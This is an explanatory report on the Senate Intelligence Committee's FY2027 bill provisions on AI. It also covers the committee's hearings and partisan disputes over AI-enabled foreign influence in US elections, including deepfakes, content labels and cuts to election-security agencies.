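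Section 711 would ban certain models from the agencies' national security systems, including systems run by contractors. The ban would apply once an agency head confirms either that a model falls short of federal guidance on sexual images of children or nonconsensual intimate images of adults, or that a federal court has found that the model generated such material. The agency would then have 180 days to remove the model.

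Despite the ban, an agency can keep a model if it adds safeguards, certifies to the DNI that they are sufficient, and notifies the intelligence committees within seven days. The agency head can also waive the ban for national security or research, and has seven days to tell the committees the reason, the cost and the plan for adding a safeguard. The company may also get a chance to fix the model. Because the ban depends on confirmation by an agency head, an agency that wants to keep a model has some reason not to investigate it thoroughly.

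Section 612, outside Title VII, would widen the 2026 act's ban on DeepSeek. Agencies would have to remove products and services provided by any Chinese entity on three US government lists, whether or not they involve AI.

### Support and dissent

All nine Republicans and five members of the Democratic caucus voted for the bill on May 20. Wyden, Heinrich and Jon Ossoff of Georgia voted against it. The published dissents don't mention the AI title. Wyden and Heinrich objected that the committee had refused to debate certain classified activities and that the annex supported them. They could not name the activities, so it is impossible to tell whether any involve AI. Ossoff published no views in the report.

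In a separate dissent, Wyden called the bill a "dramatic retreat" from oversight. The bill would end Senate confirmation for several senior officials, including the top lawyers at the CIA and the DNI's office. Wyden had also tried to restore protections for whistleblowers and to stop intelligence contractors from selling certain location data, but he lost both votes 9 to 8 along party lines. His complaint about confirmation bears on AI because the change would also cover the director of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, whom the committee wants to help lead the new briefings for AI companies. The committee would lose a chance to question the nominee about those briefings.

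Kelly did the most to shape the AI title. Four of Kelly's amendments match sections 702, 705, 706, 707 and 708, which make up nearly half of the title. Kelly argued that Congress must understand how agencies use AI and build in safeguards before problems arise. Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, was more concerned with exports. In the committee report, he claimed credit for measures against the spread of AI technology to adversaries.

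Warner said the bill would support and oversee the agencies' use of AI so that it would not create "unexpected vulnerabilities", according to the Office of Senator Warner's *Senate Intelligence Committee Passes the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). In his statement in the same release, Cotton stressed ending purchases from China and returning the agencies to clandestine foreign intelligence, and did not mention AI. Cotton has been more active on chips, and in 2025 he introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require ways to verify the location of exported AI chips.

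Some of the arguments over the wider defense bill also bear on Title VII. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), Tiahrt urged Congress to leave out measures that would harm the American AI chip industry. The Chinese government has attacked the proposed chip limits as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Neither objection was aimed at section 709, but a 90-day wait could also cost American companies sales. The committee's case for accepting that loss is that technology may be impossible to recover once it has reached an adversary.

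Others want more restrictions. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* calls for the defense act to include safety, ethical and legal safeguards for the military's AI. Sections 702 and 706 would not do that, because they govern the intelligence used for a strike and leave the military's own use of AI to other laws.

### The House's approach

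Vance reported in *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (2026) that the House Intelligence Committee had approved its own 2027 bill by July 24, with AI among its priorities. Its published AI provisions put more weight on adoption. The committee says in its summary that the bill would significantly increase funding for frontier models in intelligence and cyber missions, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill*, but the unclassified text gives no amounts. The bill would also require an evaluation of how AI could help manage the collection of open-source intelligence, which comes from publicly available information.

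The House bill would also establish in law the post of chief AI officer for the whole intelligence community. Federal News Network reported that the existing post had no basis in statute and that it was unclear whether anyone still held it. This is a problem for the Senate's bill, which relies on that officer to review agencies' AI tests, track security incidents and help direct the IARPA research. Negotiators could solve it by combining the House's provision with section 703.

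## Hearings and disputes over AI-enabled foreign influence on elections

### The inquiry into 2016

The committee developed its approach to election influence during its bipartisan inquiry into Russian interference in 2016. Warner recalled that inquiry at two open hearings in 2024, one in May (Senate Intelligence Committee, *Open Hearing*, 2025) and one in September (Senate Intelligence Committee, a second volume titled *Open Hearing*, 2025). In 2017, in response to the committee's questions, Facebook shared the first evidence of a Russian campaign that turned out to involve tens of thousands of fake accounts on Facebook, YouTube, Twitter and other sites. Fake accounts for the Tennessee Republican Party and Black Lives Matter became bigger than the real ones. In Houston, Russian operators arranged an anti-Muslim rally at the same time and place as a Muslim cultural event, and law enforcement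 had to intervene.

The committee recommended that the government and companies share more information about foreign activity, that platforms tell users more about where content comes from, and that outside researchers get help studying it. According to Warner, the committee held open and closed hearings before every federal election from then until 2024. Russia ran its 2016 influence campaign without generative AI, so that campaign is a useful baseline for judging what AI has added since.

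### May 2024: who would tell the public?

On May 15, 2024, the Senate Intelligence Committee questioned Haines, then Director of National Intelligence; Jen Easterly, director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps states protect voting systems; and Larissa Knapp, a senior Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) official. Haines said the government had never been better prepared to protect an election, but that AI let foreign operators produce convincing messages faster and adapt them to different languages and cultures.

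Haines's main example was from Slovakia, where a fake recording of a candidate seeming to discuss rigging the vote appeared online two days before the September 2023 parliamentary election. Experts soon found signs of AI, but Slovak law restricts campaigning and media commentary in the last 48 hours, so news organizations and officials struggled to expose the fake. The candidate narrowly lost, though this doesn't prove that the recording changed the result. Haines did not say who made it.

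Easterly gave a more reassuring example. Two days before New Hampshire's 2024 presidential primary, an American targeted voters with robocalls in a fake Biden voice. The state's attorney general quickly announced an investigation and told voters to ignore the calls, and the secretary of state spread the message through the media. Turnout was higher than the secretary had expected.

Rubio asked who would warn the public if a similar fake appeared just before an American election. He cited a CNN report on an exercise in which officials faced a fake Chinese video of a Senate candidate destroying ballots. According to the report, nobody volunteered to announce that the video was fake. Haines, who had not attended the exercise, said she understood the report to be inaccurate. She told Rubio that someone would make a public statement, possibly her, but that a state official might sometimes be a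 better choice. An interagency group would decide under a "notification framework", but she did not name one person in charge. Rubio predicted that whoever spoke would be accused of helping a candidate.

Angus King, an independent from Maine, called the framework a "bureaucratic nightmare" and urged immediate disclosure whenever the government knew that material came from abroad. Haines said the group could speed up its process and decide within 48 hours. Even that might be too slow, since a 48-hour process would not have given Slovak voters an answer until election day.

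Haines made more definite commitments on detection and disclosure. The intelligence community had specialists who could check suspect media with forensic tools from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. State and local officials could ask for help through the FBI. She promised Lankford that the agencies would identify particular foreign posts and either report them to the companies or expose them publicly. The Foreign Malign Influence Center, part of the DNI's office, coordinated the intelligence agencies' share of this work.

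### The companies' pledges

In February 2024, technology companies meeting in Munich signed a voluntary accord against deceptive AI in that year's elections. The day before the May hearing, Warner sent all the signatories nine questions (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Senate Intel Chairman Pushes Companies to Follow Through On Commitments*, 2024). He asked whether they attached "content credentials" to AI-generated media, how victims of impersonation could report it, and what help they gave to election officials and local media. He also wanted platforms to commit to a shared database of material that broke their rules.

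Twenty companies replied to Sen. Mark Warner and four (Gen, Inflection, NetApp and Nota) did not, according to his office's *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies* (2024). Washington Technology's *Major tech companies pledge efforts to monitor AI-based content* (2024) counted 19 replies, so one probably came late. Many companies had clear policies and tested their models before release, but Warner found "a very concerning lack of specificity and resourcing" on enforcement. Few companies gave victims a clear way to report impersonation. Warner was most worried that the companies had no robust, standard way to tell one another about harmful fakes, because a foreign campaign can move from one platform to the next.

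### September 2024: the companies testify

The Senate Intelligence Committee heard from Kent Walker of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Brad Smith of Microsoft, and Nick Clegg of Meta on September 18, 48 days before the election. X, formerly Twitter, had answered Warner's letter but did not send a witness.

Smith said that a Russian group had that morning posted an AI-enhanced video in which Vice President Kamala Harris appeared to say things she had never said. He also attributed the Slovak recording to a Russian group. According to Smith, the group released it on Telegram through the private account of a prominent official's spouse, and on the same day a senior Russian official accused the United States of plotting to buy votes and steal the Slovak election, which matched the story in the recording. If Smith was right, AI supplied only the audio, and the operation also depended on the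 spouse's account, good timing and the Russian official's accusation.

Warner and Kelly displayed fake Fox News and Washington Post web pages from a Russian operation known as Doppelganger. The pages copied the sites' design, advertisements and reporters' bylines, and a reader could spot the fraud only from the web address. Clegg said that generating AI stories that resemble real media was a hallmark of Russian interference, while Warner conceded that the pages might not be what people had thought of as AI. Meta had blocked about 5,000 accounts and pages linked to Doppelganger in three months that year, but some of the operation's pages had still appeared on Facebook.

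Much of the hearing was about labels. Content credentials are data attached to a file that record its origin and any changes, while a watermark is a signal embedded in the image, sound or text itself. A platform can read either one when a user uploads the file and then warn viewers. Clegg pointed out that Russian operators won't add these signals. He thought the only reliable defense was to remove the networks of fake accounts behind the material. Credentials are better at proving that material is genuine. The Republican National Convention, for example, used them on more than 4,000 images that summer, with Microsoft's help.

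Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, suggested labeling posts by country of origin, perhaps with an "R" for Russia. Smith called the idea interesting but made no commitment. Ossoff asked what the companies would do about a damaging deepfake they had identified but could not trace to a foreign government. Clegg said Meta would label it and could also show it to fewer people. Smith also favored labeling it and notifying the public, and Walker added that Google would alert the FBI's foreign influence task force.

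Warner asked how many Americans had seen the Russian fakes, how many Russian advertisements had got through, and how many extra staff each company would have for the 48 hours before and after the polls closed. He wanted preliminary answers within about a week. Walker agreed to provide the advertising data. The printed record includes later written answers from all three companies.

### How much AI changed

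The companies' testimony was less alarming than the senators' warnings. Walker said foreign operators were using AI to make fake websites, articles and social media posts more efficiently, but that it had not yet brought a "sea change". Clegg said AI had not so far stopped Meta from disrupting foreign campaigns. The companies had an interest in saying that their defenses worked, and the most dangerous weeks were still ahead. But Warner came to largely agree. In a March 2026 letter to 17 companies, he wrote that a Russian attempt to smear a vice-presidential candidate and the New Hampshire robocalls had "largely failed" to affect the 2024 elections in a meaningful way (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media*, 2026). That concession carries weight because he was using the letter to press for stronger safeguards.

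One reason may be that deception was already easy without AI. Warner said at the May hearing that foreign governments had hired unwitting people through freelance websites and had apparently paid celebrities on Cameo, which sells personal video messages, to help with anti-Ukraine propaganda. In September, Walker said that most of the disinformation Google saw about Gaza used real pictures from other wars.

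The intelligence agencies' assessment of the 2024 election could settle some of these disputes, but Gabbard chose not to release a declassified version, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Padilla Demand Urgent Briefing on Foreign Election Threats From Gabbard* (2025). In their final public update before the vote, the agencies said that Russia, Iran and China still intended to undermine confidence in American democracy, but intent is much easier to establish than whether such efforts had an effect.

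Warner argued in 2026 that AI had since become far more capable. But the new example his office gave that March was domestic. The National Republican Senatorial Committee had just released AI-generated videos of a senator and a Senate candidate. In August, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence complained about adversaries' use of American AI for influence campaigns, but it did not name a campaign or estimate any effect on voters. None of this shows how much AI affected the midterms.

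### The cuts and the missing briefings

After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration cut back much of the system that Haines and Easterly had described. Warner wrote that it had curtailed the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which Congress had authorized, and dismantled election security efforts at the FBI. The administration also stopped funding a center that shared threat information with local election officials.

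The change at CISA was especially large. Easterly had told the committee that since the start of 2023 her agency had carried out more than 340 cybersecurity assessments and 70 practice exercises for election officials, and had recently hired ten regional election advisers. In early 2025 the administration fired over a third of CISA's career workforce and halted all its election security work, according to a letter in *Ahead of Midterm Elections, Warner Presses DHS* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). The administration's budget proposal for fiscal year 2027 would eliminate the agency's election security program, including 14 jobs.

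As vice chairman, Warner could no longer call hearings himself. On September 15, 2025, he and Alex Padilla of California, the senior Democrat on the Rules Committee, asked Gabbard to arrange a briefing for senators on foreign election threats by October 10. They asked again on February 10, 2026. On May 8, the two officials who shared the post of election threats executive briefed some Senate staff, which showed that the coordinating job still existed, at least in name.

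By June 10, the administration had met only one of these requests, that staff briefing, according to *Warner, Padilla, Peters Demand Answers on Election Security Preparations* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner. The FBI and CISA had not given the briefings senators had requested. Nor had the senators received any intelligence reports on election threats, despite what they called "multiple statutory requirements". Warner, Padilla and Gary Peters of Michigan asked for regular staff briefings until the election and a briefing for all senators by June 25. This is the Democrats' account, but it is specific enough that the agencies could disprove it if it were wrong.

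It is unclear whether Cotton held an open hearing devoted to the subject. Gabbard discussed foreign influence when she testified to the committee in March 2025, but Warner mentioned no hearing like the two in 2024 in his letters over the next 15 months. If Cotton held none before the midterms, he ended the practice Warner had described.

### The argument over speech

Warner argues that the country dismantled its defenses just as AI was making deception easier. States run elections, but they cannot gather foreign intelligence themselves. Companies see only their own platforms, and Walker admitted that Google probably could not know how much it was missing even on its own. A warning also has to come within hours, which is hard if officials have not already agreed on who will give it. Warner often points out that the first Trump administration did this well. In 2020, Iranian operators sent threatening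 emails to voters while posing as the Proud Boys, a far-right group, and senior officials jointly exposed them. In a later Senate speech, reported in CyberScoop's *Top Senate Intel Dem warns of ‘catastrophic’ cyber consequences*, Warner gave that administration much of the credit for the security of the 2020 election.

Cotton thinks the threat from online propaganda is exaggerated. At the September hearing he cited the committee's report on the 2016 election, which found that Twitter users produced more election content in about three hours than all the Russian agents combined. He was more worried about hackers who might delete voter registrations or cut off a city's electricity on election day. His comparison shows how small the Russian output was, but it is weaker evidence of its reach, since a few posts can draw a large audience. Warner said the Russian campaign had generated hundreds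 of millions of views.

More fundamentally, Cotton objected that efforts to stop foreign propaganda had suppressed American speech. In October 2020 the New York Post published a story based on a laptop belonging to Hunter Biden, the son of then-candidate Joe Biden. Fifty-one former intelligence officials signed a letter suggesting Russian involvement. Twitter blocked the story, and Facebook showed it to fewer people for a few days. Rubio and Cotton stressed that the story was not Russian disinformation. Clegg said Meta regretted its decision and no longer limits the reach of stories while fact-checkers consider them.

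This episode is strong evidence against hasty judgments by platforms but weaker evidence against the offices that the administration cut, since the letter's signatories had left government, the companies made the decisions, and the Foreign Malign Influence Center did not yet exist. Republicans have a better example in the pandemic, when officials pressed Meta to remove certain posts about COVID-19, as its chief executive later acknowledged. The administration makes a similar charge against CISA. Defense One's *CISA's sharp reductions in election-security assistance could leave midterms vulnerable, senator says* (2026) quotes a spokesperson for the agency's parent department, who said that under Biden it had focused on "censorship, branding, and electioneering". In his office's *Warner Responds to Partisan Attack on CISA* (2025), Warner answered a similar attack from the Senate Commerce Committee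 by saying that Biden's officials had made good-faith efforts to tip off platforms about foreign campaigns, while Trump and his allies were coercing the media.

Rubio raised a harder problem. Foreign operators often amplify opinions that Americans already hold, such as opposition to aid for Ukraine. If the government announces that Russia is promoting an opinion, Americans who hold it can look like Russian agents, even if the announcement is true. King's rule of disclosing the source without judging the content would not remove this stigma.

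The claim that the offices duplicated one another's work also has some merit. In May 2024 the DNI's office, CISA, the FBI and the CIA all had some role in exposing foreign fakes, and Rubio could not find out who was in charge. That is a good reason to give one office the lead, but it doesn't justify cutting several offices unless another has taken over their work.

The two parties disagree less than they appear to. Rubio said that platforms should take down the fake news sites, and Warner said that Americans may say what they like, however foolish. Microsoft's *Securing US elections from nation-state adversaries* (2024) listed free expression and protecting voters as the company's two guiding principles. Under Cotton, the committee still supports sharing intelligence on foreign influence campaigns with AI companies, and it wants a classified report on what hinders the removal of foreign terrorist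 recruitment content from social media. At the same time, section 506 of the 2027 bill would limit the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office to matters with a foreign connection and stop it from collecting information on Americans.

### What evidence could settle

Several of these disputes are about facts that the government or the companies could release:

- **AI's effect in 2024.** A declassified assessment could show which foreign campaigns used AI and whether it helped them reach more people or avoid detection. Platforms' viewing figures would help too, though neither could show exactly how many votes changed.
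- **Censorship.** Knapp testified that the FBI gave companies details such as internet addresses and phone numbers linked to foreign adversaries, and let them decide what to do. Records of such tips, including any from CISA, would show how often they concerned Americans' lawful posts and whether officials pressed for removal.
- **Duplication.** If the work continued elsewhere after the cuts, the agencies should be able to name who now authenticates suspect media and warns candidates, and how long each step takes.
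- **Lost help for states.** In May 2026 Warner asked for lists of CISA's election training, exercises and responses since January 2025. Comparing them with Easterly's figures would show how much support had disappeared.

Evidence can't settle how much risk to lawful speech is acceptable in order to expose a foreign campaign, or whether officials should speak up when Russia is spreading an opinion that millions of Americans sincerely hold.
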